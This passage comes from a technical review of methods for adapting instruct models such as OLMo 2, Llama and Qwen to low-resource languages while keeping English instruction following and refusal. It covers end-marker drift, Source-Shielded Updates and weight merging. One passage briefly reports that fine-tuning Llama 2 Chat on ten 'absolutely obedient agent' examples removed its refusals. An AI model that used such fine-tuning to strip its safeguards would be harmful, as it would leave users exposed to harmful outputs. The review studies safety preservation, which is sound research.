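The method may not work with the kind of text most developers have. Chen and Lee also tried Wikipedia text, on which the model had a perplexity of at least 30, but they report success only with instruction data on which the perplexity was 15 or lower. They write that the method needs such data and that this data can be hard to find in some languages. This is a serious limitation for a language like Burmese.

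Rewriting the web pages used for training might reduce forgetting. Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026), in *BYOL*, used a large multilingual model to make web text in Chichewa and Māori clearer and better structured before training on it. This could lower the text's perplexity, but they started from a base model, so their results can't show whether an instruct model would forget less.

If a developer cuts long web pages into fixed-length pieces and ends every piece with the end-of-turn marker, the model may learn to stop in the middle of a sentence.

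### Why a missing marker can fade

The training loss gives one reason why the markers might matter. At each position, the model computes an internal vector h, and the score of a token is the dot product of h with that token's row in the output head. If p is the probability the model gives to the token, the gradient of the loss on its row is

- (p − 1)h if the token comes next in the text
- p·h if it does not.

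Each update moves a row in the opposite direction to its gradient. The row of the token that comes next moves toward h, which raises that token's score in similar contexts. All other rows move away from h, in proportion to their tokens' probabilities. These updates therefore only ever lower the score of a special token that never appears in the text.

This hardly matters for most chat markers, because the chat software inserts them and the model never has to generate them. The exception is the end token, which marks the end of the assistant's turn. As Lambert explains, a model keeps generating until it produces this token. If the token's score falls too far, the model may finish its answer and then keep writing, as Chen and Lee's model did when they trained it without the template.

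#### When the push is too small to matter

The push depends on p, so it is strongest where the model expects an answer to end, such as after a complete paragraph. Suppose the same vector h comes up n times, and let c be the learning rate times the squared length of h. Each time, the marker's score falls by c·p. When p is small, this gives approximately

1/pₙ ≈ 1/p₀ + cn

where p₀ is the marker's probability at the start and pₙ its probability after n repetitions. The table shows the result for c = 0.01 and n = 10,000.

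| Probability at the start | Probability afterward |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | about 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.0001 | 0.000099 |
| 0.000001 | almost unchanged |

With plain gradient descent, the effect therefore shrinks as the marker's probability falls. It is negligible where the model already gives the marker almost no probability, as it probably does at most positions on a web page.

Most developers, however, use Adam or a variant such as AdamW, which Chen and Lee used. These optimizers divide each weight's gradient by an estimate of its recent size plus a tiny constant, often 10⁻⁸. A very small gradient that keeps the same sign can therefore still cause a nearly full-sized step, unless it is small compared with the constant. A low probability alone doesn't rule out the effect. Freezing the output head would stop the marker's row from moving, but changes in other layers could still alter h and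 lower the marker's score.

#### Other things the template might do

Besides adding an end marker, the template makes the new text look more like the conversations from post-training, so the model may need to change less to fit it. Chen and Lee added the whole template at once, so their results don't show whether it helps for this reason or because of the end marker.

*The Future of Facts* (2026), a study of teaching instruct models new facts in English, adds some support for keeping the template. Training without it "strongly degraded" instruction following, though the paper gives no scores for this comparison. The researchers therefore put each sentence in a user's turn and never used the assistant's turn. If this layout works as well as Chen and Lee's, the benefit doesn't depend on presenting the new text as the assistant's words.

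Training one model with the full template and another with only the end marker added to plain text would show how much the marker contributes. A quick check that needs no further training is to take a model that has already learned the language from plain text and raise the marker's score by a fixed amount as it writes. If the model then stops at the right point and its answers are otherwise good, the marker's lowered score was probably the main problem. Copying the marker's original row back into the output head would be a similar test.

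The template could affect refusal differently. When Lyu and colleagues trained Llama 2 Chat on math problems without chat markers, the model kept more of its refusals if the test prompts included the markers. The training may have changed the model's behavior mostly on prompts without markers. Putting the new text inside the template would remove this difference in format between training and chat, and might weaken refusals while preserving the model's ability to end an answer. Researchers could test this by giving both of Chen and Lee's trained models harmful requests in English and Chinese and counting the refusals.

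## Freezing the weights that carry the old behavior

A developer can also keep the same training text and limit which weights training can update. In the earlier example with two weights, freezing the sensitive one prevented most of the damage and kept most of the learning. A real model has billions of weights, so the developer needs a way to guess, without much computation, which ones the old behavior depends on. Yamaguchi and colleagues designed Source-Shielded Updates (SSU) for this purpose and compared it with other restrictions on OLMo 2. SSU preserved nearly all of the 7B model's English instruction following and refusal, and most of the 13B model's. Some of the other methods protected one of these behaviors much better than the other.

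### How the method chooses weights

Most of a language model's weights are in matrices. Each matrix W turns a list of input numbers x into a list of outputs y = Wx. The weight θᵢⱼ, in row i and column j of W, multiplies input j, and the result is added to output i. A column therefore holds all the weights that multiply one input, and a row holds all the weights that contribute to one output.

SSU has five steps:

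1. Run the original model on 500 examples from OLMo 2's own instruction data, and record the inputs to each matrix.
2. Score each weight as sᵢⱼ = |θᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖, where ‖Xⱼ‖ is the square root of the sum of input j's squared values over all that text.
3. Add up the scores in each column.
4. Freeze the half of the columns with the highest totals.
5. Continue pretraining on the new language, setting the gradients of the frozen weights to zero.

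The score comes from Wanda, a method for deciding which weights to delete when shrinking a model. SSU trains the embedding matrix and output head in full, without scoring them. For the 7B model, scoring took about 95 seconds on one GPU. Training then took nine and a half hours, about as long as full fine-tuning.

Suppose a matrix has two outputs and three inputs, and the scoring text is a single token with inputs 2, 1 and 10. Because there is only one token, these numbers are also the values of ‖Xⱼ‖.

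| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (row 1, row 2) | 0.5, 0.4 | −2.0, 1.0 | 0.3, −0.6 |
| Size of the input | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Scores | 1.0, 0.8 | 2.0, 1.0 | 3.0, 6.0 |
| Column total | 1.8 | 3.0 | 9.0 |

Half of three columns rounds down to one, so SSU freezes column 3, which has small weights but a large input. A method based only on the weights would freeze column 2.

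### What a frozen column protects

Yamaguchi and colleagues write that freezing a column of W "leaves the corresponding output dimension of Y unchanged". This conflicts with their definition, in which each column corresponds to one input dimension. Every output depends on all the inputs, so training the other columns can still change any of them for the same token.

| Frozen part | Output 1 | Output 2 |
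|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.0 | −4.2 |
| Nothing | 3.3 | −2.9 |
| Column 3 | 2.3 | −3.9 |
| Column 2 | 3.2 | −3.0 |
| Row 1 | 2.0 | −2.9 |

Both outputs still change when column 3 is frozen. Freezing a row would hold one output fixed if the inputs stayed the same, but in a real model the earlier layers keep changing them. The paper's footnote on freezing rows makes the same error by describing a row as the connections from a single input. The error affects the explanation but not the measured scores.

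The example suggests a better explanation. Aguilar (2026) points out in *What Should We Freeze?* that changing a weight by δ changes the output by δ times the input, regardless of the weight's original size. Freezing column 3 blocks the changes that an input of 10 would have magnified, so each output changes by 0.3 instead of 1.3. If this is why SSU works, the size of the inputs should matter more than the size of the weights.

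The tests on Igbo fit this prediction. Yamaguchi and colleagues froze half of the 7B model's inner weights in several ways.

| Frozen half | IFEval | Safety suite |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 67.5 | 85.1 |
| Nothing frozen | 36.9 | 81.6 |
| Columns, by weights and inputs (SSU) | 67.0 | 85.1 |
| Columns, by inputs only | 67.8 | 84.3 |
| Columns, at random | 56.4 | 83.8 |
| Columns, by weights only | 49.7 | 82.8 |
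| Rows, by weights and inputs | 54.8 | 84.6 |
| Single weights, by weights and inputs | 45.7 | 82.9 |

Freezing columns chosen by their inputs alone preserved IFEval as well as SSU did, while choosing them by their weights alone did worse than choosing at random. The poor result for freezing single weights also makes sense, because a small weight that multiplies a large input scores lower than the larger weights in its column. It may therefore be left unfrozen, even though changing it disturbs the output as much as changing them would.

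The scoring text made very little difference. The Igbo model scored 67.3 on IFEval and 84.9 on safety with Alpaca, a public set of general instructions, in place of OLMo 2's own data. It scored 68.2 and 85.2 with only 128 of the original examples. This helps developers, who often can't get a model's original instruction data. It also suggests that the important columns have large inputs for most English text, in which case SSU isn't selecting anything specific to refusal. Scoring the columns on ordinary English web pages would be a simple test of this.

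### English scores at two sizes

Yamaguchi and colleagues compared SSU with two other methods that train about half of the inner weights. Half Fine-Tuning (HFT) freezes whole matrices at random, such as two of the four attention matrices in each layer. Gradient-Mask Tuning (GMT) computes gradients on the new text and keeps only the half with the largest absolute values, choosing again as training goes on. The table gives averages over the five languages.

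| Method | 7B IFEval | 7B safety | 13B IFEval | 13B safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67.5 | 85.1 | 76.3 | 82.1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 45.6 | 79.7 | 44.8 | 73.7 |
| GMT | 52.8 | 79.5 | 49.7 | 75.5 |
| HFT | 62.1 | 82.6 | 63.1 | 78.5 |
| Random columns | 60.8 | 83.5 | 63.0 | 78.3 |
| SSU | 66.9 | 85.0 | 73.0 | 80.5 |

At 7B, SSU prevented 97% of the IFEval loss and 98% of the safety loss that full fine-tuning caused. At 13B, it prevented 90% and 81% of those losses, respectively. The 13B model lost only 1.6 points on safety, but these results don't show whether the protection weakens further in larger models.

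GMT didn't protect the 7B model's safety score at all. It selects weights by their gradients on the new text, which favors the changes that teach the model the language fastest, whether or not English behavior depends on those weights. GMT also repeats the selection throughout training, so nearly any weight can change at some point.

SSU also protected coding ability. The original 7B model solved 44.5% of the HumanEval problems. After training on Hausa, it solved 39.0% with SSU and 12.8% with full fine-tuning. Yamaguchi and colleagues take this as a sign that SSU protects logic and reasoning that don't depend on a particular language. However, OLMo 2's instruction data include programming examples, so the scoring text may have helped SSU identify the columns that matter for code.

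The SSU runs used plain text without chat markers, and the output head was free to change, so the score of the marker that ends an answer could still drift. The 7B model nevertheless kept almost all of its IFEval score. Drift in the marker's row of the output head therefore can't be enough to cause the large losses under full fine-tuning, at least in this model.

The paper that introduced SSU compared the methods without tuning each one, so a competing method might do better with its own settings.

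### When only one behavior survives

AdaLoRA, a version of LoRA that gives more of its trainable add-on weights to the matrices where they seem most useful, tied with SSU on IFEval at 7B, both scoring 66.9. But its safety score fell to 82.4, a drop half as large as the one from full fine-tuning. The contrast is greatest in Igbo.

| 7B model after training on Igbo | IFEval | Safety suite | Translation into Igbo |
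|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 67.5 | 85.1 | 23.0 |
| AdaLoRA | 66.9 | 80.5 | 22.3 |
| Rows frozen | 54.8 | 84.6 | 36.9 |
| Full fine-tuning | 36.9 | 81.6 | 36.7 |
| SSU | 67.0 | 85.1 | 37.1 |

The AdaLoRA model followed checkable instructions almost as well as the original. Yet its safety score was lower than that of the fully fine-tuned model, which had lost nearly half its IFEval score. This is the clearest evidence so far that continued pretraining can weaken refusal without weakening instruction following. The 4.6-point drop in safety score is several times the likely sampling error. The drop seems to have grown with training, since the score was 83.7 after 20 million tokens and 80.5 after 200 million. There was only one full run in Igbo, but AdaLoRA's result in Hausa was similar, with 64.6 on IFEval and 80.6 on safety.

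The AdaLoRA model followed instructions about as well as the original, so a difference in that ability can't explain the difference between their safety scores. The earlier comparison between Nepali and Igbo was less clear, because the Igbo model may have looked safer only because it was too damaged to carry out jailbreaks.

The model with frozen rows shows the opposite pattern. It lost 12.7 points on IFEval and only half a point on safety. The small safety loss is weaker evidence, because the model's poor instruction following could have helped it resist jailbreaks and because even full fine-tuning on Igbo lowered safety by only 3.5 points.

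For a developer, the practical consequence is that a method that passes an IFEval check still needs its own refusal test.

### Remembering and learning

AdaLoRA caused little forgetting partly because it taught the model little of the new language. Averaged over the five languages, the 7B model's score for translating into the new language was 20.1 before training and 19.9 afterward, while its reading comprehension score fell from 33.4% to 31.8%. SSU raised these scores to 31.0 and 40.3%, slightly above full fine-tuning's 30.7 and 39.3%.

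The learning rate may partly explain this result. AdaLoRA ran at 5 × 10⁻⁵, the same rate as full fine-tuning. In Li and Lee's Chinese experiment, LoRA changed Llama 2 Chat only modestly at 3 × 10⁻⁵, but at ten times that rate it did more damage than training all the weights. A higher rate might have taught OLMo 2 more Igbo but also weakened its English more.

Later work also describes both sides of this trade-off. In *Mask the Target*, Xu, Garg and colleagues (2026) found that LoRA causes especially severe forgetting when the new data differ greatly from the model's original training or alignment data. According to *AQL-Lite* (2026), a recipe for Arabic, small add-ons alone may change a model too little for a new language. The recipe therefore uses add-ons throughout the model but trains some layers in full. It starts from a base model and adds instruction and safety tuning afterward.

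Yamaguchi and colleagues also tried two other methods of choosing a small set of weights to train. S2FT trains a small part of the model, by default about 1.5% of one kind of feed-forward matrix. LoTA uses a short trial run on the new text to decide which weights to train. The table shows average relative changes for the 7B model in Igbo. The English average includes chat, safety and general tests, but not translation.

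| Method | Loss in English | Gain in Igbo |
|---|---|---|
| S2FT, default size | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| S2FT, about eight times as large | 8.2% | 15.0% |
| LoTA, 90% frozen | 7.6% | 23.9% |
| LoTA, 50% frozen | 19.9% | 31.7% |
| SSU, 50% frozen | 4.0% | 30.7% |

Models trained with S2FT or LoTA learned more Igbo when more of their weights could change, but they also lost more English. SSU has the same tradeoff, but with the same share of weights frozen, the SSU model learned nearly as much Igbo as the LoTA model and lost only a fifth as much English.

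Yamaguchi and colleagues ran SSU on Igbo with 0% to 87.5% of the weights frozen. English chat and safety scores generally rose as they froze more, and several English scores leveled off once around 60% were frozen. Igbo scores tended to fall, with general knowledge dropping sharply above 37.5%. Translation from Igbo into English also declined, because it requires understanding Igbo. They recommend freezing at least 60% if English matters most, less than 40% if the new language does, and 50% otherwise. HFT followed a similar curve with lower scores, while GMT did poorly in English at every setting.

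Researchers have also tried freezing larger parts of a model:

- *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation* (2026) used a model that sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Over 800 million tokens, training only selected experts largely preserved the model's grammar scores in languages it had already learned, while full fine-tuning lowered them substantially.
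- *Exploring Two-Phase Continual Instruction Fine-tuning for Multilingual Adaptation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that freezing selected layers reduced the damage to English from training on multilingual instructions.

Both results concern general language ability, so they are not evidence that these methods protect refusal.

### Answers that mix two languages

Some adapted models answered English questions partly in the new language. When asked how to look after a wooden table, the HFT model trained on Igbo began, "To take care nke a wood table, clean ya na a soft duster". The SSU model answered in English.

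Yamaguchi and colleagues ran a language identification program on the models' AlpacaEval answers and counted an answer as mixed if the program's confidence that it was English was below 0.9, so an answer entirely in Igbo also counted. For the 7B models, the share of mixed answers was 1.0% with SSU, 6.4% with HFT and 16.9% with GMT.

They say that mixing partly explains the differences in chat quality, but a rough calculation suggests that it explains only a small part. Suppose every mixed answer lost but would otherwise have won as often as the original model's answers did. Mixing alone would then have lowered GMT's win rate from 32.6% to 27.1%, but the actual rate was 12.5%. For HFT, mixing would explain about 2 of the 15 points lost. Most of the decline must have come from answers that were in English but worse.

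Mixed answers could also distort the safety scores. The program that grades the answers may misclassify a refusal or a harmful answer that starts in English and continues in Igbo. The published counts of mixed answers cover only ordinary questions, and the rate could be different for harmful requests.

### Longer runs, new tokens and refusal in the new language

SSU has had few tests outside its original setting. Yamaguchi and colleagues repeated the Igbo experiment on Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, which scored 79.7 on IFEval originally, 79.9 after SSU and 71.7 after full fine-tuning. The safety scores are much less informative because even full fine-tuning barely lowered them, from 78.6 to 77.8. The SSU model scored 78.1.

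Aguilar independently tested SSU's columns, though by teaching the model invented facts rather than a language. Every run compared froze the attention weights of Qwen3-1.7B and about 35% of its feed-forward weights, but the method for choosing those feed-forward weights differed. Aguilar measured accuracy on whichever of three English multiple-choice tests came out worst. The original model scored 57.7%. After training, the score was 48.7% with SSU's columns, 45.8% with single weights chosen by the Wanda score and 42.6% with random weights. Aguilar's own method, which estimates how much a change to each weight would disturb the output, scored 50.2%, but its lead over SSU was too small to be a clear improvement. When training lasted four times as long, it led SSU by 3.8 points, and by 4.9 points in another small model.

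A method that looks adequate after a short run may fall behind in a longer one. SSU's language runs used 200 million tokens, a thousandth of what SEA-LION v3 used. SSU chooses which columns to freeze once, at the start, and training keeps updating the other half of the inner weights, along with the embedding matrix and output head. Over billions of tokens, the frozen columns could come to receive inputs very different from those that made them important.

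Protecting old abilities may also limit new-language learning more in other settings than it did in OLMo 2. *Preserve to Expand* (2026) applied SSU to multilingual speech recognition, together with a weight-merging method. Freezing the columns chosen by SSU's usual scores preserved the original languages best, but freezing random columns often let the model learn the new language better. In OLMo 2, freezing SSU's columns had preserved English much better than freezing random ones, and the model had also learned the new languages slightly better.

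A more basic objection is that SSU still trains the model to predict raw text token by token. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, blamed this objective for the forgetting. They instead rewarded a model when its translations between Chinese and Tibetan had the right meaning. It scored about five points higher on a Chinese reading test than a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way. But the ordinary fine-tuning used a learning rate 40 times as high and ran for three passes instead of one, so smaller weight changes could explain the difference. The method also needs reference translations or headlines, which a developer with only raw text doesn't have.

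The SSU experiments all kept the original vocabulary, so its effect on models with added tokens is unknown. The frozen columns can't adjust to new tokens' unfamiliar input vectors. This might slow learning, or keep the large early errors on new tokens from damaging English behavior. Running SSU on Qwen3 in Telugu with and without new tokens would be a good test, since new tokens caused most of the chat damage there.

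It is also unknown whether a shielded model refuses harmful requests in the new language. SSU scores its columns on existing instruction data, which for OLMo 2 is almost all in English, and every prompt in the safety suite is in English. The translation format check gives some reason to doubt that well-preserved English behavior carries over. The 13B SSU model met all the conditions in 88.4% of its translations into Igbo but only 3.5% of those into Amharic, where it rarely used the right full stop. Refusal could vary just as much between languages.

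## Restoring lost behavior by combining weights

Developers have to set up Source-Shielded Updates before training starts, but they can apply two other methods afterward. Both use simple arithmetic on saved copies of the weights and need no conversations in the new language. The chat vector transfers the effect of post-training to a base model that has learned the language. ElChat mixes the weights of the weakened instruct model with those of the original. In three newer models, ElChat recovered a third to a half of the lost IFEval score, and in two of them it restored nearly all of the lost math score. ElChat's effect on refusal is unknown.

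### Two ways to combine weights

Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, subtract a base model's weights from those of its instruct version. The difference, which they call the chat vector, is everything that post-training changed. They continue pretraining the base model on the new language and then add the vector:

θ_new = θ′_base + (θ_instruct − θ_base)

The prime marks weights after training on the new language. The method only works if the developer can get both versions of the model.

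ElChat needs only the instruct version. Yamaguchi and colleagues first train it on the new language, with added tokens, and then repair it in two steps:

1. Merge each layer with the same layer of the original model: W_new = (1 − α) W_instruct + α W′_instruct.
2. Copy the special tokens' rows from the original embedding matrix and output head.

The merge follows an arc instead of a straight line, but the straight-line formula gave nearly the same scores. The merge skips the embedding matrix and output head because added tokens have made both larger than the originals.

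Here is what both methods do to two weights, with α = 0.5.

| | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.20 | −0.50 |
| Instruct model | 0.26 | −0.40 |
| Chat vector | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Base model after the new text | 0.35 | −0.45 |
| The same, plus the chat vector | 0.41 | −0.35 |
| Instruct model after the new text | 0.40 | −0.46 |
| The same, merged with the original | 0.33 | −0.43 |

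Rearranging the formulas shows how the methods are related:

- Chat vector: θ_new = θ_instruct + (θ′_base − θ_base)
- ElChat's merge: W_new = W_instruct + α (W′_instruct − W_instruct)

The chat vector and ElChat both start from the original instruct model and add weight changes from training on the new language. The chat vector adds the full change from training the base model, while ElChat adds part of the change from training the instruct model.

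Keeping only part of an update can reduce the harm to the old loss more than it reduces the gain on the new text. In the earlier two-weight example, halving the long conflicting update cuts the rise in the old loss from 1.35 to 0.40 and keeps half of the estimated gain. Freezing the sensitive weight led to a smaller rise and a larger gain, but a developer can try a merge after training.

### The chat vector in Chinese and Korean

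Huang and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese. They also trained some versions on about 80,000 Chinese instructions with answers written by GPT-4. They applied the vector to these models and to Chinese-LLaMA 13B, which other developers had already adapted.

In the table, GPT-4 graded answers to 80 Chinese questions on a 10-point scale. An automatic classifier assigned the toxicity score, which ranges from 0 to 1. The unsafe share is an average over seven kinds of harm, each tested with 200 Chinese prompts, and GPT-3.5 judged the answers. The last column covers the same safety prompts.

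| Model | Answer quality | Toxicity | Unsafe answers | Answers in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, Chinese text | – | 0.16 | – | – |
| Base, Chinese text, chat vector | 7.03 | 0.07 | 6.1% | 62.6% |
| Instruct, Chinese text | – | 0.11 | – | – |
| Base, Chinese text and instructions | 6.13 | 0.09 | 21.4% | 99.9% |
| Instruct, Chinese text and instructions | 6.46 | 0.08 | 7.9% | 99.9% |
| Base, Chinese text and instructions, chat vector | 7.37 | – | 3.4% | 100% |
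| Chinese-LLaMA, chat vector | 7.07 | – | 0.7% | 20.9% |
| Chinese-LLaMA, half the chat vector | 4.61 | – | 16.2% | 99.9% |

The order of training affected toxicity. An instruct model that underwent continued pretraining on Chinese text scored 0.11, while a base model that was trained on the text and then had the vector added to its weights scored 0.07. Neither model had been trained on Chinese conversations.

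The shares of unsafe answers are harder to interpret, because the vector also made the model answer in English again. With the full vector, Chinese-LLaMA gave almost no unsafe answers, but only a fifth of its answers were in Chinese. With the vector at half strength, it answered in Chinese, and 16.2% of its answers were unsafe. Much of the apparent safety at full strength may therefore come from the answers being in English.

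The model also trained on Chinese instructions provides better evidence. It answered nearly every safety prompt in Chinese with or without the vector, and adding the vector cut its share of unsafe answers from 21.4% to 3.4%. So adding a vector from mainly English post-training can, by itself, make Chinese answers safer, at least in a model that can already answer in Chinese. The unsafe share doesn't measure how often the model refuses, though, because the prompts cover subjects such as mental health, where good advice is also a safe answer.

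Adding the vector preserved English performance much better than instruction tuning in Chinese did. A 7B model pretrained further on Chinese text and then given the vector scored 7.04 on the English version of the questions, compared with 7.91 for Meta's instruct model and 1.64 for a model tuned on Chinese instructions. In Korean, a model with the vector scored 6.08, and one tuned on instructions scored 4.15.

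Later results are mostly favorable too. *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2024) used the same subtraction on Llama 3 after training it on 500 million tokens of new text. The resulting models averaged about four points higher than the instruct models it compared them with. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports that a Cantonese model built this way from Qwen3 8B beat Alibaba's official version. But a 30-billion-parameter model that uses only some of its weights for each token scored 1.94 points below the official one. Most of that loss was on English MMLU, where the model had trouble ending about 4% of its responses.

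*Merge and Conquer* (2026) added weights for Basque, Galician, Catalan and Spanish to instruct models. It found that the merged models improved greatly in these languages and mostly kept their ability to follow instructions, though that ability remained partly sensitive to merging.

### The comparison on Llama 3.1 and Qwen

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested both methods on the models that had lost a lot from new text and added tokens. The table gives the English scores, averaged over the same languages as before.

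| Model | Test | Original | Text and new tokens | Chat vector | ElChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 73 | 34 | 38 | 47 |
| | GSM8K | 84 | 33 | 33 | 58 |
| | AlpacaEval | 34.4 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | IFEval | 70 | 40 | 39 | 54 |
| | GSM8K | 70 | 51 | 50 | 70 |
| | AlpacaEval | 30.8 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 16.6 |
| Qwen3 14B | IFEval | 65 | 55 | 30 | 60 |
| | GSM8K | 83 | 68 | 45 | 81 |
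| | AlpacaEval | 30.7 | 8.1 | 6.1 | 9.1 |

The chat vector improved instruction following in the two older models. It raised the IFEval score of Llama's adapted base model from 13 to 38 without any training on instructions. But an instruct model trained on the new text scored about as high with no repair. In Qwen3, the vector raised the adapted base model's score only from 27 to 30.

It isn't clear why the vector worked so poorly there, even though *CantoneseLLM v2* got good results with a smaller Qwen3. Adding two sets of weight changes works well only if each still has roughly the effect it had alone. That becomes less likely as the changes get larger, and Yamaguchi and colleagues had added 10,000 tokens.

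ElChat did better than the chat vector on almost every test in the table. Its recovery was uneven, most clearly on AlpacaEval, where it lifted Qwen2.5 to more than half its original score but left Llama near 2. On Llama's MT-Bench conversations, the chat vector slightly beat ElChat, 3.04 to 2.92 out of 5, while the original model scored 3.93. The repaired Llama models also remained 7 points below the original on MMLU and 12 points below it on a set of hard reasoning tasks, so the damage was not limited to chat.

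The repair caused only small losses in the new languages. The merged models kept the faster generation and usually stayed within three points of the unrepaired ones on language tests. The largest loss was about six points, for Qwen2.5 on reading comprehension. On Bengali math, the repaired Llama solved 51% of the problems, compared with 30% for the original and 26% before the repair, presumably because it could now combine the original's arithmetic with the Bengali it had learned.

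In the paper on Source-Shielded Updates, Yamaguchi and colleagues write that repairs after training "largely fail". That is a fair description of the Llama results but too harsh for Qwen2.5's math results. They did not run either repair on OLMo 2, so the repairs can't be compared directly with shielding. They suggest combining shielding with merging in future work.

### Merging and copying need each other

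The researchers also tried each of ElChat's two steps alone on Llama 3.1. MGSM here is the average for Bengali and Telugu.

| Repair | IFEval | GSM8K | MGSM | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 33 | 27 | 2.52 |
| Copying only | 34 | 40 | 37 | 2.53 |
| Merging only | 39 | 37 | 32 | 2.65 |
| Both | 47 | 58 | 46 | 2.92 |

On IFEval, copying alone had no effect and merging alone added five points, but together they added 13. On GSM8K, they added seven and four points separately and 25 together. The combination probably works better because the original special tokens' vectors only work well if the layers that process them are close to the original layers.

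Training had updated only the outer four layers, so the merge changed nothing in the others, where the weights it combined were identical. It kept 70% of the update in the outermost layers and 50% in the next ones.

Copying the special tokens' rows changed even fewer weights. A Llama 3.1 conversation uses four kinds of special tokens, and their rows contain about 33,000 of the model's eight billion weights. Yet after the Amharic training, copying these rows raised the merged model's GSM8K score from 15 to 57. After the Burmese training, it raised the score only from 66 to 72. Either the amount the special tokens drifted or the effect of that drift must have varied greatly with the language.

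Copying probably also produced most of the gain in Qwen3, although the researchers published no ablation for that model. They set α to 0.9, so the merge removed only a tenth of the update, but the Telugu version's GSM8K score still rose from 51 to 84.

### Erased or no longer triggered

If a model gives an unhelpful answer after further training, it may have lost an ability, or it may still have the ability but no longer use it when prompted. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* that the second case is common. They divide task performance into underlying knowledge and "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to the task. They call forgetting spurious when a model loses only the alignment.

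The best evidence in "Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models" comes from an experiment with invented biographies. A small model was pretrained on facts about 100,000 people and taught to answer questions about them. When it was then trained on questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 updates.

To find out whether the old facts were gone, researchers retrained saved copies of the model on half of the old questions and tested them on the other half. The copy from update 150 recovered to nearly 100%, and the final copy to 96%. The retraining data did not contain the answers to the test questions, so the copies must still have held the facts.

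Llama 2 7B Chat began with a safety score of 100% on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. Zheng and colleagues trained it on ten examples that gave it the identity of an absolutely obedient agent, and the score fell to 0%. They then trained it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals that the original model had written, and the score returned to about 99%.

This second result is weaker evidence than the first. A model can't guess facts about a stranger, but it might learn a general policy like refusing from ten examples, even if it had never refused before. A model that refused everything would also score 100% on AdvBench, which contains no harmless requests. A useful control would be to give the same ten examples to the Llama 2 base model. If the base model needed many more examples to reach 99%, the instruct model had probably kept some of its old refusal behavior.

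The damage was also much smaller than in language adaptation, which uses hundreds of millions of tokens rather than ten short examples. A long training run may well cause both kinds of harm.

#### A shift that hides old answers

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, separated the two kinds of harm inside a model. They taught OLMo 2 1B new facts and tracked old facts that it had answered correctly before. Their explanation runs as follows:

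1. The new answers share one region of the vocabulary, so early updates push the model's internal vectors for all facts, old and new, in a common direction.
2. The push favors the new answers, which now outscore the correct answers to old questions.
3. The old vectors keep most of their positions relative to one another, so the information that tells the old facts apart is still there.
4. Smaller changes, different for each fact, build up more slowly and do lasting damage.

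If this is right, removing the shared part of the weight changes should restore recall of the old facts. To test this, the researchers subtracted the single strongest direction from the total change in each weight matrix. Recall largely returned. Subtracting a random direction of the same size had no effect.

Continued training sometimes undid the push on its own. This happened when the new facts were arbitrary, because the model eventually had to learn each one separately. The push remained when the model could partly guess the answers from the subjects, as one might guess a carmaker from a car model, because the common direction kept helping.

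A new language looks more like the second case. Nearly every next token in Amharic text is Amharic, and patterns shared by all the documents help predict it from beginning to end. If so, the push toward the new language would persist, which might be why some adapted models drift into it when answering in English. ElChat's results also fit this explanation. When Qwen2.5 translated into English, original tokens made up 95% of its output after the repair and at most 71% before it. But Palit and colleagues studied facts, and nobody seems to have removed the strongest direction from a language update and then counted refusals.

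### What a merge can prove

ElChat's gains can't show that the lost behavior was still in the damaged model, because merging brings back weights from a model that never lost it. With α at 0, the merge returns the original layers, which would restore the behavior even if training had erased it completely. Part of any recovery at α = 0.5 could have the same cause.

A failed merge doesn't prove that a model has lost an ability. In the biography experiment, Zheng and colleagues tried to undo the forgetting by subtracting some of the weight changes. They could raise accuracy on the old facts only from 11% to 23% while keeping the new ones, even though retraining had shown that 96% of the old answers were recoverable. Similarly, Llama's AlpacaEval score of 2.2 after ElChat doesn't prove that the model has lost the ability to write good answers.

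Copying the special tokens gives better evidence because it restores so few weights. It raised the merged model's GSM8K score after Amharic training from 15 to 57. The rows of four tokens can't hold the ability to solve math problems, so that ability must already have been in the other weights. Much of the GSM8K loss was therefore a failure to trigger the ability or to answer in the right form. The evidence is weaker for IFEval, where copying added only eight points to the merged model and none to the unmerged one.

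Which layers are trained may also matter. In the biography experiment, Zheng and colleagues traced the loss of task alignment mainly to the embedding matrix and the lowest layers. In the safety experiment, freezing the lowest six layers reduced the rate of successful attacks from 99.8% to 1.15%. The language runs that ElChat repairs trained the embedding matrix and the lowest two layers, so they may have concentrated the changes in the most sensitive part of the model.

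### Refusal after merging

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, come closest to measuring refusal after this kind of repair. They fine-tuned models on tasks that included following instructions in Chinese and Hindi, which made the models more harmful, and then added a "safety vector" to the weights. Harmful answers fell from 18.6% to 5.1% in models fine-tuned with small adapters, and from 9.2% to 1.5% in models whose weights were all fine-tuned. This suggests that adding weights can restore safe behavior without losing the ability to do the new task. However, they trained the models on instructions paired with answers rather than on raw text, and they measured harmful answers rather than refusals.

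Claims that merging preserves safety behavior in models trained on raw text have hardly any numbers to support them. Zamir and colleagues write that merging their Chichewa and Māori models with a general instruct model preserves the instruct model's safety behavior, and cite earlier work in support. The ElChat study reports safety scores, but they don't measure refusal.

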